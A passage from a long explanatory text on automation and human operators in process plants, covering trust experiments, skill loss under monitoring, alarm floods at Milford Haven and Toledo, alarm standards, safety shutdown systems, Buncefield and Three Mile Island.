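For *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with 12 male students in Japan. The pump could respond exactly, deliver 10% more than requested, or vary at random, and its display could be accurate or wrong in two similar ways. After at least eight training sessions, each student ran each of the nine combinations four times and rated the pump after every run. Three students failed to keep enough milk in the main vat and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine students.

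These students left the pump in automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Trust again correlated with time in automatic, but only at 0.31; its correlation with the number of manual pump adjustments was stronger, at −0.48. Three of the nine students used only manual control and three used only automatic, so much of the relationship may reflect lasting differences between people rather than decisions to take over as trust fell. In interviews, students said they had chosen automatic because they found the task hard and expected automatic control to give them a better score, which fits John Lee's finding about self-confidence.

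Muir and Moray's finding about how trust develops also failed to replicate. They had found that people's trust rested at first on faith that the pump would cope in future, then on whether they could depend on it, and finally on whether they could predict what it would do. In the replication, reported in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), dependability was the best predictor throughout. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) followed with further experiments. How trust develops is therefore unsettled, but the link between trust and use has appeared repeatedly. All of these results come from simulators, where burning a batch of milk had no real consequences, so they are weak evidence of how often operators in a real plant would take over.

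### What operators lose when they only watch

An operator who takes over must be able to run the plant, and Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes this harder. Designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails. As the system becomes more advanced, more may depend on the operator who steps in, but that operator gets less practice.

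The first loss is manual skill, especially the sense of how far to move something and when. Suppose the column's tray is 1 °C too cool and the operator has taken over the steam. The right correction is an extra 0.5 tonnes of steam per hour, which takes four minutes to have its full effect. A practised operator makes this change and waits. An operator who has forgotten the delay sees a rise of only 0.25 °C after the first minute, decides that the change was too small and adds another 0.5 tonnes per hour. The tray ends up 1 °C too hot, and the operator has to reverse course, probably overshooting again. Bainbridge adds that the operator may then be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or the corrections themselves are causing the swings. Since something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, taking over requires more skill than normal operation.

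Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build it by acting on a process and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace that experience. At the time, most of the people overseeing automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the next generation would not have those skills.

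An operator taking over also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a process manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been monitoring has to work out what the plant is doing after the trouble starts, possibly during an alarm flood.

People are poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a heater upstream of the column is slowly failing, and the feed arrives a little colder each day. The temperature controller keeps the tray on target by raising the steam from 10 tonnes an hour to the engineers'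 maximum of 12. By the time the tray starts to cool and the operator takes over, the steam is already at its maximum.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Operators had their own reasons to resist automation. Skill gave them standing at work and outside it, and the assurance that they could take over. Without it, the job was boring but still carried heavy responsibility. This suggests that the operators switched to manual more to practise than out of stubbornness, though Bainbridge does not report what they said about it.

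Shoshana Zuboff studied a related change in pulp mills in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators had judged the process partly by sight, touch and smell, but computer control moved them to rooms where they had to work from figures on a screen. Zuboff distinguished the older skill, which came from physical contact with the process, from an "intellective" skill of reasoning from data. On this view, operators can gain the second skill while losing the first, provided the company teaches it and gives them the authority to use it. Lee and See cite the book as evidence that some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit.

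The loss of contact matters because operators did more than control the process. In *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*, Anyakora (1971) concluded from a survey of operators' work that they also did much of the work of detecting faulty instruments.

Later experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and John Lee found that they checked untrusted controllers more often. Reliable software therefore tends to get less attention. The evidence that skill fades is more indirect. Bainbridge points to studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new level smoothly while inexperienced ones made it oscillate. Those studies compared different people rather than testing the same operators before and after years of monitoring, so they can't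 show how fast skill fades or how much remains.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem depends on design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed research on adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as conditions change, and found that operators performed tasks better and understood the automation better. Limited research also suggested that they recognised failures and recovered from them more easily. Researchers disagree about how far any such results apply to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions for complex work at all.

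### Keeping the ability to take over

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. This maintains their skill on the real process, but the plant loses some of the controller's benefit each time. If the column's controller is off for half an hour in each of three shifts a day, the cost is at most $270 a day. The practice is cheap for one column but expensive for a large unit, where a mistake could also do harm.

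Bainbridge said the company must provide a simulator where hands-on practice is impossible. Phister had asked for regular drills in 1959 for the same reason. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. They can learn to recognise some faults from static pictures of a control panel, but if the clue is how a reading changes over time, the simulator has to show that change. Shepherd (1992) likewise held that a simulator should reproduce the task and need not closely resemble the control panel. This makes useful training affordable for more plants. Shepherd also warned against relying on full-time instructors, who may lose their up-to-date knowledge of the process.

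No simulator can cover a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies and give practice in solving problems, because an operator who has only learned to follow procedures won't know what to do when none applies. Training for advanced control often has a different aim. The one-day course that Boder recommends uses simulations of the operators' own units to help them get the most out of the controller. An operator could do well on it and still be unable to run the unit without the controller.

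Better displays help with the other half of the problem, knowing what the software is doing. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed how operators worked with predictive controllers and found that the operators' screens relied on tables of numbers. They designed a display to support decisions instead. Such a display could help an operator see that one clamp is holding back the feed, or that the steam has been rising slowly for a week, but it cannot teach the operator when to make a manual correction.

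Taking over also requires enough people. In the 1970s International Paper used small computers to drive valves directly at several of its mills. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* reports that a mill had to add an operator whenever its computer was down. Only the company's process control engineers could reload and restart it, and they were all based in Mobile, Alabama. To restart the computer in Panama City, Florida, they drove about four hours with a carload of spare parts, then reloaded it from paper tape, a slow process that sometimes failed and had to start again. These mills kept manual and analogue controls, but the operators' ability to run a mill by hand also depended on who was available that day.

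In 1981 the company opened a mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, with no manual back-up. It relied on more rugged, fully duplicated computers, and the mill stopped if they did, so nobody there had to stay in practice at running it without them. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a process has to be kept stable rather than shut down, and there are a few minutes to think, the plant still needs somebody who can run it.

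## Alarms and the return of control to operators in an upset

An alarm is usually how operators learn that they have to take over. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. The software has detected something it cannot or may not correct, and the decision passes to the operator, who often has only a few minutes to make it.

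### From alarm to action

The operator's response depends on four stages: detection, display, diagnosis and action. Suppose the outlet valve at the base of the example column sticks, and liquid starts to collect there. The high-level alarm is set at 80%, the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and the liquid will do damage at 100%. The plant has ten minutes. With invented but plausible times, they might go as follows:

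| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The level passes 80%, and the software waits to rule out noise | 0.5 |
| Display | The operator notices the alarm and acknowledges it | 1 |
| Diagnosis | The operator compares flows and rules out a faulty gauge | 4 |
| Action | An outside operator walks to the valve and opens a bypass | 3 |

This leaves a minute and a half for the level to stop rising. If the operator first has to deal with three other alarms, at half a minute each, none of that time is left.

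*Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for a defined response to every alarm and enough time to carry it out. Engineers can give the operator more time by lowering the level at which the alarm sounds. A setting of 70% would give the operator 15 minutes, but ordinary swings in the level would set off the alarm more often, and people stop responding to an alarm that is usually false.

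Diagnosis is difficult because one fault can set off many alarms. A stuck valve might cause a high level in the column, a low flow downstream and later a high pressure, and the operator has to work back from these to the valve. *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, a 1976 review by Lees, described computers at two British nuclear power stations, Oldbury and Wylfa, that did some of this work by using an "alarm tree" to trace a group of alarms to the original fault. Lees found the idea very attractive, but it took a very large engineering effort.

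### Alarms that cost nothing

On the old instrument panels, an alarm was a light with its own wiring. *Rationalize Your Alarm Management Problems Away*, by the consultancy exida, puts the cost at about $1,000 per alarm. Panels also had limited space, so engineers had to decide which alarms they needed. In a modern distributed control system (DCS), the standard software for one measurement comes with alarms for high, very high, low and very low values, for rapid change and for a bad signal. A plant with 1,000 measurements could switch on all 6,000 alarms without buying anything, while the same alarms on a panel would have cost about $6 million.

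Control Global's *How to succeed at alarm management* adds that engineers had less control over who added alarms once the alarms were in software, because a new one no longer needed a wire to the panel. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, observed the same tendency in nuclear plants that combined digital systems with older equipment. Engineers also have more reason to add alarms than to remove them, because a new alarm covers a risk at no cost and they may have to explain a removal after an accident.

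Lees's review suggests that alarm systems were already a problem before plants converted to the DCS in the 1990s, although Hollifield (2021) writes in *The Evolution of Alarm Management* that they "were not always a problem" then. In 1976 many systems had too many alarms, some of them permanently on, and those on process computers were generally as bad as the conventional ones. Software therefore enlarged a problem that panels already had.

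### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than an operator can read and act on. The best-known one occurred at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. On a Sunday morning, an electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit. Operators shut down most of the affected plant but tried to keep the catalytic cracking unit running. It exploded about five hours later, at 1:23 p.m.

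The main problem was in the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. Its outlet valve closed during the disturbance and stayed closed when the feed returned, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column until it was full, and could then escape only through the pressure relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas.

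A drum that catches liquid ahead of the flare then filled too. An earlier modification had reduced how fast pumps could empty it, and HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists modifying the plant without assessing the consequences as one of the failings. Liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe, which broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. These formed a cloud that ignited about 110 metres away. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

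The false valve indication made diagnosis much harder. Control screens often display the signal sent to a valve, which matches the valve's position only if the valve has moved. An operator can check by comparing the flow into a column with the flow out of it. If liquid enters and none leaves, the column must be filling. But the screens at Milford Haven, as HSE notes, did not provide the necessary overview of the process, so the operators had to compare the flows using separate displays.

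The two operators had no time to find the cause. The official investigation counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. If reading and acknowledging an alarm takes five seconds, 275 alarms require 23 minutes of work, and the operators had 22 minutes between them. The alarm priorities were little help because 87% of the alarms were classed as high.

### Benchmarks and standards

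EEMUA, an association of companies that own and operate industrial plants, wrote its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, with input from HSE and first published it in 1999. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a fourth edition. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's main benchmarks as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

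The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, or 25 times the benchmark for an upset. That benchmark covers the start of an upset, but the operators faced this rate after five hours of trouble. Human Factors 101 cites another alarm flood, at Esso, in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

EEMUA 191 also recommends giving high priority to only 5% of alarms, medium to 15% and low to 80%. According to the automation supplier ABB, the guide says operators are not accountable for missing an important alarm if management has failed to reduce alarm rates to a reasonable level. Operators had often taken the blame for such mistakes before.

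Two formal standards followed, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation in 2009 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, in 2014, according to Spartan Controls, another supplier. Under these standards, a plant needs a written reason for each alarm. A team records the likely cause, the operator's response, the time available to respond and the consequence of doing nothing. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. The consequence and the available time determine each alarm's priority.

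IEC 62682 also requires plants to sort alarms into classes, each with common rules for matters such as training and testing. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that alarms meant to prevent or limit a major accident are "highly managed", meaning they get more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than general alarms.

Other rules limit how often an alarm sounds and when it may be hidden. If the column's level alarm is set at 80% and the level moves between 79.5% and 80.5%, the alarm sounds on every upward swing. A deadband of 2 points keeps it from sounding again until the level has dropped below 78%, so it sounds only once. A time delay has a similar effect, because the level must stay above 80% for some seconds before the alarm sounds. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm they already know about, which hides it for a set time. Software can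 suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm in a unit that is shut down.

Plants must also measure how well the alarm system performs. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, based on at least 30 days of data. The Norwegian guidance *Principles for alarm systems design* also calls for a set of "key alarms", including every important safety-related one, that stays visible and usable during a flood.

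### Toledo, 20 September 2022

A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, tested this approach. BP's alarm guidance defined an alarm flood the same way as ISA-18.2, and the refinery already had alarm priorities, shelving and some suppression based on the plant's state. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, reconstructed the day of the fire in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

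Shortly after 7 a.m., a relief valve opened and the vibration broke a small drain line, releasing naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. Operators shut down the unit that normally treated the naphtha and bypassed another, the coker gas plant, but kept the crude distillation unit running. From 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. "Almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in," one board operator recalled of the evening.

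Two board operators were at the console that evening. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other had come in to help. At 4:56 p.m. the shift removed all light crude oil from the feed. This upset the distillation column, and a drum connected to its top began to fill. At 5:41 a board operator opened a valve to send the excess naphtha to a tower in the coker gas plant, which was then handling only vapour. The tower filled and overflowed through the bypass into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

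The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It had high priority, but the console received 55 alarms between then and 6:17, and the operator took six or seven minutes to radio the outside operators. They found the drum full and began to drain it by hand, a common task at the refinery. There was no written procedure for a high level in this drum and no instruction to find the source first.

Naphtha kept flowing into the drum. When outside operators opened a small valve at one of the level gauges, the gauge's reading dropped to zero, falsely suggesting that the drum was emptying. Two of the operators, who were brothers, then removed a cover from a larger valve and released naphtha onto the ground. A nearby gas detector sounded its horn, but a configuration error had disabled the corresponding alarm in the control room. The vapour ignited at 6:46 and killed both men.

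A board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from at 7:04, which was 54 minutes after the first drum alarm. The operator then fixed the problem from the console by closing the valve to the coker gas plant.

The alarms did indicate the problem. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the mix drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also shelved the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower.

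The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by overwhelming and distracting the operators, and that with fewer alarms they might have found the source and closed the valve in time. It also blamed the refinery's reliance on human intervention, its failure to shut the unit down or put it into circulation, and its failure to learn from earlier incidents. In 2019 naphtha had overflowed along the same route, but operators dealt with it before it reached the furnaces.

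The table compares both accidents with EEMUA 191. The two descriptions in quotation marks are EEMUA's, as CSB cites them.

| Benchmark or event | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Steady operation | 1 or fewer |
| First ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 |
| "Hard to cope with" | 20 to 100 |
| "Definitely excessive" | More than 100 |
| Toledo, average over 12 hours | 52 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |
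| Toledo, worst ten minutes before the fire | 281 |

Twenty-eight years after Milford Haven, with guidance and standards in place, operators faced a slightly higher peak alarm rate. The standards had more effect on ordinary days. In January 2022 the Toledo console averaged fewer than five alarms an hour and was in alarm flood 0.18% of the time, well within the ISA-18.2 target.

CSB traced part of the problem to measuring by the month. The 1% target allowed 7.2 hours of alarm flooding a month, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood on a single shift and still meet it. The Toledo flood lasted longer and would have broken the target, but a monthly figure shows this only afterwards. There was an earlier warning during the start-up in July 2022, when the console was in flood for 13% of the time, which BP's guidance rated as "challenging", its worst category.

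CSB recommended that the International Society of Automation add targets for individual alarm floods to ISA-18.2, including a peak rate. The refinery, under its new owner, has since adopted EEMUA's guidance for upsets and now analyses floods daily as well as monthly. It also reviews every instance of a console exceeding a set number of alarms in ten minutes. CSB has closed its recommendation on the subject.

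### Fewer alarms or less reliance on operators

One response to these accidents is to give operators fewer and better alarms. CSB thought that deadbands and delays would have made the Toledo flood more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. By its figures, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources in the 75 minutes before the fire, and six of those sources produced nearly half of the total. But even if every source had sounded only once, the console would have averaged 27 alarms every ten minutes, nearly three times the threshold for a flood. Getting below the threshold would have required hiding the alarms from most sources altogether.

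Hiding alarms creates its own problems, as the two shelved alarms on the tower showed. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, reviewed published evidence on alarm reduction and found that reducing alarms had been less successful than people expected, apparently because it deprives operators of information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA 191 can mean cutting alarms roughly tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition. An overview display would help operators stay aware. CSB notes that the operators at Toledo, like those at Milford Haven, had no display that revealed the overflow by comparing the flows in and out.

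The alternative is to stop relying on the operator for the critical action. Lees concluded in 1976 that operators were likely enough to act effectively in an emergency to be very useful, but not likely enough to be relied on for safety, and that plants were turning to automatic trips for this reason. Analysts nevertheless continued to count on operators in risk assessments. Under HSE's guidance, they can treat an alarm with an operator's response as reducing a risk by a factor of up to 10, or by more if it meets the stricter standard for safety systems.

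Suppose an upset would overfill a vessel once in ten years if nobody acted, and risk assessors assume that operators fail to respond one time in ten. The assessors would then expect the vessel to overfill once in 100 years. But the upset may also cause an alarm flood. If operators fail to respond half the time during an alarm flood, the vessel overfills once in 20 years, five times as often as the assessors expected.

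The design of the coker gas plant at Toledo had included an interlock that would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the level in the tower was high. In 2016 a design team appears to have deleted it, reasoning that relief valves were enough. CSB concluded that such an interlock would have stopped the overflow automatically. It would have responded to the high level whatever the cause, so the operators would not have needed to make the diagnosis that took them 54 minutes.

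The operators had opened the valve because the drum upstream was filling quickly. An interlock that closed the valve would have moved the problem back to the drum, and somebody would still have had to cut the feed or shut down the crude unit. Lees also warned that automatic protection tends to be drastic and that a company cannot afford to keep shutting its plant down, so he wanted operators to correct problems before a trip was needed.

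The evidence from Toledo supports automating an action when the correct response to a measurement is nearly always the same, as when a tower is about to overflow. This is true even if the event takes half an hour to develop, because an operator facing a flood of alarms may spend that time on others. Better alarms are more useful where the right response depends on the cause, or where the choice is between keeping a troubled unit running and shutting it down.

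After the fire, the refinery added an alarm that warns when the liquid in the mix drum is probably a hydrocarbon such as naphtha, and a limit in the control system that stops the naphtha valve from opening more than 41%. A new valve drains the drum automatically when the level reaches 5%. Operators can normally open or close this valve themselves, but if the drum is not emptying, the system locks the valve open, and they can regain control only by activating a separate bypass.

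## Safety shutdown systems that act without the operator

The interlock missing at Toledo would have closed a valve without waiting for anyone to diagnose the problem. Plants assign such actions to a safety instrumented system (SIS), the shutdown equipment that is separate from the control layers. It overrides operators and control software but can take only the few actions its designers chose in advance.

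### Sensors, logic and valves

Suppose the example column normally runs at a pressure of 5 bar. An alarm sounds at 6 bar, and the shutdown system acts at 7. A relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open, opens at 8. One night the condenser loses its cooling water and nobody responds to the alarm. At 7 bar, the shutdown goes as follows:

1. Three pressure sensors, each with its own connection to the column, send their readings to the logic.
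2. The logic checks whether at least two of the three readings are 7 bar or higher.
3. If they are, it cuts the current to a small pilot valve. This releases the compressed air that was holding open a shut-off valve in the steam line.
4. A spring closes the shut-off valve, and the column stops boiling.
5. A switch on the valve confirms that it has closed, and a message appears in the control room.

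The flow controller uses a different steam valve from the shutdown system. HSE's *Control systems* warns against assuming that a control valve can also isolate a flow, and notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. Because the shutdown system acts by removing current, a cut wire or a loss of compressed air also closes its valve. The plant then loses production but stays safe. Emergency cooling is harder to design this way because it needs power and water to work.

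Voting among three sensors protects against both missed and false trips. Suppose each sensor fails to register a high pressure 1 time in 50. The system misses the high pressure only if at least two sensors fail at once, which happens about 1 time in 850 if their failures are independent. A single false high reading also cannot shut the column down.

HSE distinguishes trips, like the one above, from interlocks. A trip acts after a measurement passes a limit, and normally stays in effect until a person resets it. An interlock stops an operator or a control system from doing something dangerous, such as opening the steam valve when no cooling water is flowing, and releases by itself when the condition clears. In terms of the five powers, a trip takes emergency action and an interlock vetoes. Engineers set the limits for both, so they decide what will happen in an emergency, perhaps years before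 it occurs.

Plants gave relays, which are electrically operated switches, the authority to shut down a process long before they gave comparable authority to optimising software. Lees reported in 1976 that plants were turning to automatic trips. Predictive control had had its first trial only three years earlier, and operators at most sites can still switch a predictive controller off. Relays were easier to trust because engineers could test them completely. A technician can try all eight combinations of readings for a circuit with three on–off inputs in an afternoon, whereas a program with 30 such inputs has more than a billion combinations.

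Many companies therefore kept computers out of their trip systems. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, reported this in an October 1981 IChemE newsletter, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. He explained that a software fault could stay hidden until an unusual combination of conditions triggered it. Hardware could also malfunction. At one ICI plant, a microprocessor was supposed to switch off all its outputs if a power failure lasted more than 20 seconds, but it opened every valve and restarted every pump.

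By 1987 companies were replacing relays with programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers. Margetts gives one reason in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*. In a batch reactor, the right way to shut down depends on the stage of the batch. While the reactor is filling or emptying, it is enough to stop and set the valves to their safe positions. Once the reaction is under way, the reaction itself has to be stopped, which in Margetts's example meant emptying the reactor into a tank of cold water. A program can choose between these responses. Margetts accepted that testing every combination of inputs and outputs was very difficult, if not impossible. The example reactor therefore also had a bursting disc, a plate that breaks at a set pressure and does not depend on software.

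### Bypasses

Technicians need a way to stop the system from acting while they work on it. To calibrate one of the column's pressure sensors, they bypass it so that the logic ignores its reading. A low-flow trip also needs a bypass at every start-up, since the flow begins at zero. HSE expects plants to control who may authorise a bypass, and to secure, record, monitor and review each one.

Bypassing a sensor also changes how the remaining two vote. If the logic still needs two high readings to trip, both sensors must work, and the chance of a missed trip rises from about 1 in 850 to about 1 in 25. If one high reading is enough, the chance falls to 1 in 2,500, but a single false reading can shut the column down. Engineers have to choose between these when they design the logic, because the technician with the bypass key is unlikely to weigh the two risks.

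### Protection that fails together

The 1 in 850 figure holds only if the sensors' faults are independent. *Averting dangers of automated controls* (Lieberman, 2019) describes a refinery tower where several protections failed for the same reason. In April 1975 Lieberman was in charge of a unit at Amoco's Texas City refinery and noticed on a daily round that a local gauge on the depropaniser, a column that separates propane, read 450 pounds per square inch. The tower normally ran at 290 and was designed for no more than 360. Its relief valve should have opened at 320.

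A corrosion-inhibiting chemical had plugged both the relief valve and the tap through which the control system measured pressure. The controller raised the pressure by adding steam, so a false low reading would have made it add more. The high-pressure alarm used the same tap, so it could not warn anyone. Lieberman switched the steam to manual control, guided by the local gauge, and moved the alarm to a different point on the tower.

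An automatic trip on that tap would have failed along with the alarm. Three sensors on the tap would have done no better than one, because they would all have read the same trapped pressure. If such a tap is plugged 1 time in 100, the chance of a missed trip is at least 1 in 100, however many sensors share it. Moving the alarm removed the shared tap, but the same chemical could still have plugged both the new connection and the relief valve. To make safety systems independent, engineers must install separate equipment and also look for common causes of failure, such as a dirty fluid, a shared power supply or a shared maintenance crew.

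Britain's Buncefield fuel depot had a separate switch meant to stop a tank from overflowing. *Buncefield*, a joint report by HSE and the Environment Agency as the COMAH Competent Authority, explains why the switch failed to do so. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912. At 3:05 a.m. the level gauge stuck, so the reading on the control room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and at about 6:01 the vapour exploded, after more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

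The depot appeared to have several layers of protection:

| Protection | What it depended on | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching the level | The gauge | Reading had stopped rising |
| Three high-level alarms | The same gauge | Could not sound |
| Automatic shutdown and final alarm | Independent switch | Inoperable |
| Emergency stop button on the screen | A connection to the valves | Never installed |

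The independent switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after testing. The supplier had not explained this, and the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they did not fit one. Without it, the lever could stay in, or fall into, the position that disabled the switch. The switch was in effect on bypass, without authorisation or any record, and nobody on site knew.

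The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, and supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. They did not record these failures consistently, so the operations manager did not know how often they happened. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. The supervisors also had little control over two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the one filling Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They could have stopped it themselves only by telephoning another terminal or using an emergency call point on the neighbouring site.

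The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) recommended that depots install automatic overfill protection that was physically and electrically separate from the gauge. Guidance then did not require the final protection to be automatic at staffed sites. Without automatic protection, an operator would both watch the gauge and respond to the independent alarm, so a distraction could defeat both.

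The board also recommended that the receiving site have ultimate control over filling and be able to stop or divert a delivery without help from elsewhere. Because a sudden stop can cause problems upstream, for example at a refinery that is still producing the fuel, the board accepted that some sites could divert the flow or stop a pump instead of closing a valve. Separate automatic equipment would not have been enough by itself. Buncefield already had an automatic switch, which failed because of how people had tested and maintained it.

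### Mistakes in the specification

A protective system can also fail when all its equipment works. In the same newsletter, IChemE published Kletz's account of a batch reactor under computer control. The designers had programmed the computer to respond to any plant fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all its outputs unchanged. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil.

Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had started to increase the cooling water to a condenser, when a signal indicated that oil was low. The computer then held the water at the low starting rate. The operators investigated and found that the signal was false, but by then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve opened and discharged the contents into the air.

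The computer did what its designers had specified. Their rule could stop a change halfway, a weakness it shared with the frozen setpoints of early supervisory control. A team had studied the plant's hazards but treated the computer as a "black box" and did not ask what it would do in each situation.

Kletz wanted designers to consider each fault separately for each stage of operation. This takes much more work than writing one general rule, since a reactor with 50 possible faults and four stages needs 200 decisions, most of which will probably never matter. He also wanted designers to consider what independent back-up a plant might need. On the reactor with the gearbox alarm, a separate trip could have turned the cooling fully on at a high temperature, regardless of how the computer was handling the alarm.

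*Out of control* (2003), first published in 1995 by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that specification was the most common source of trouble. The shares below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

| Stage where the main cause arose | Share | Incidents |
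|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 22 of the 34 incidents (65%), the main cause was present before the system went into service. Testing the finished system against its specification would have missed most of these causes, because the specification itself was inadequate.

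Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, reports the first results of an earlier HSE analysis of a group of accidents and incidents. Poor specification of what the system should do accounted for just over 10%, and a lack of back-up and safety devices for more than 30%. Together they come close to the 44% in the later analysis, so that category may combine them. If it does, the most common failing was that nobody had specified enough protection in case the control system went wrong.

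The study shows that reliable components would have prevented only a minority of the incidents in its sample. The sample is small, so one more or one fewer incident in a category would change its share by three percentage points. It also consists of incidents that came to HSE's attention. The study covers control systems in general and counts only failures, so it cannot show how often shutdown systems work or whether computers fail more often than relays.

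### Three Mile Island and the last word

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, overrode an automatic safety system that was responding correctly. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system had opened and then stuck open. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the signal to the valve and not its position. (The outlet valve at Milford Haven misled operators in a similar way 15 years later.)

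Emergency pumps started automatically and injected cooling water. Another instrument showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the reactor, so the operators concluded that the cooling system was too full and cut back the injection. In fact, water was escaping through the open valve. The core overheated and partly melted.

If the operators had been unable to reduce the injection, the pumps would have kept supplying water. The accident is good evidence against letting people cancel an emergency action based on an indirect reading. It is weaker evidence that automatic systems should always be able to overrule people. The emergency pumps could replace lost water, but people eventually had to find the leak and close it off.

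On Kletz's reactor, the automatic response was wrong, and an operator who turned up the cooling by hand would have prevented the release. Lieberman was also right to switch the steam from automatic to manual control in 1975. The difference was the quality of the information. Lieberman had a second gauge and checked that it was accurate before acting.

Five years later Lieberman made the opposite mistake while starting up a sulphur unit. A young engineer pointed out that the inserts protecting the reactor's tubes were glowing yellow, a sign that they were close to 3,000 °F, but Lieberman, who had designed the plant, trusted a thermometer that read 1,800 °F. Someone had pushed the sensor's housing only halfway through the brick lining, so the reading was too low. The inserts overheated, and the unit was out of service for two weeks. Lieberman now switches to manual whenever an instrument contradicts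 what can be seen on the plant. That rule would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the misleading instruments seemed to support the operators' decision.

Whether operators should be able to cancel an automatic safety action also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose emergency cooling starts ten times, nine of them unnecessarily. Each unnecessary start costs $50,000, and the tenth start prevents an accident that would cost $50 million. An operator who correctly cancels all nine saves $450,000. Letting the operator cancel is worthwhile only if the chance of wrongly cancelling the tenth is below 0.9%, because 0.9% of $50 million is $450,000.

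Few operators could meet that standard. Risk assessors usually assume that operators fail to act on 1 alarm in 10, and HSE accepts 1 in 100 only where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures cover failures to act rather than actions wrongly cancelled, but 0.9% is demanding by comparison. If the accident would cost only $500,000, the operator could be wrong up to 90% of the time and the veto would still save money. The case for leaving the final decision to the automatic system is strongest where it prevents a disaster and a false trip costs little.

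### From guidance to international standards

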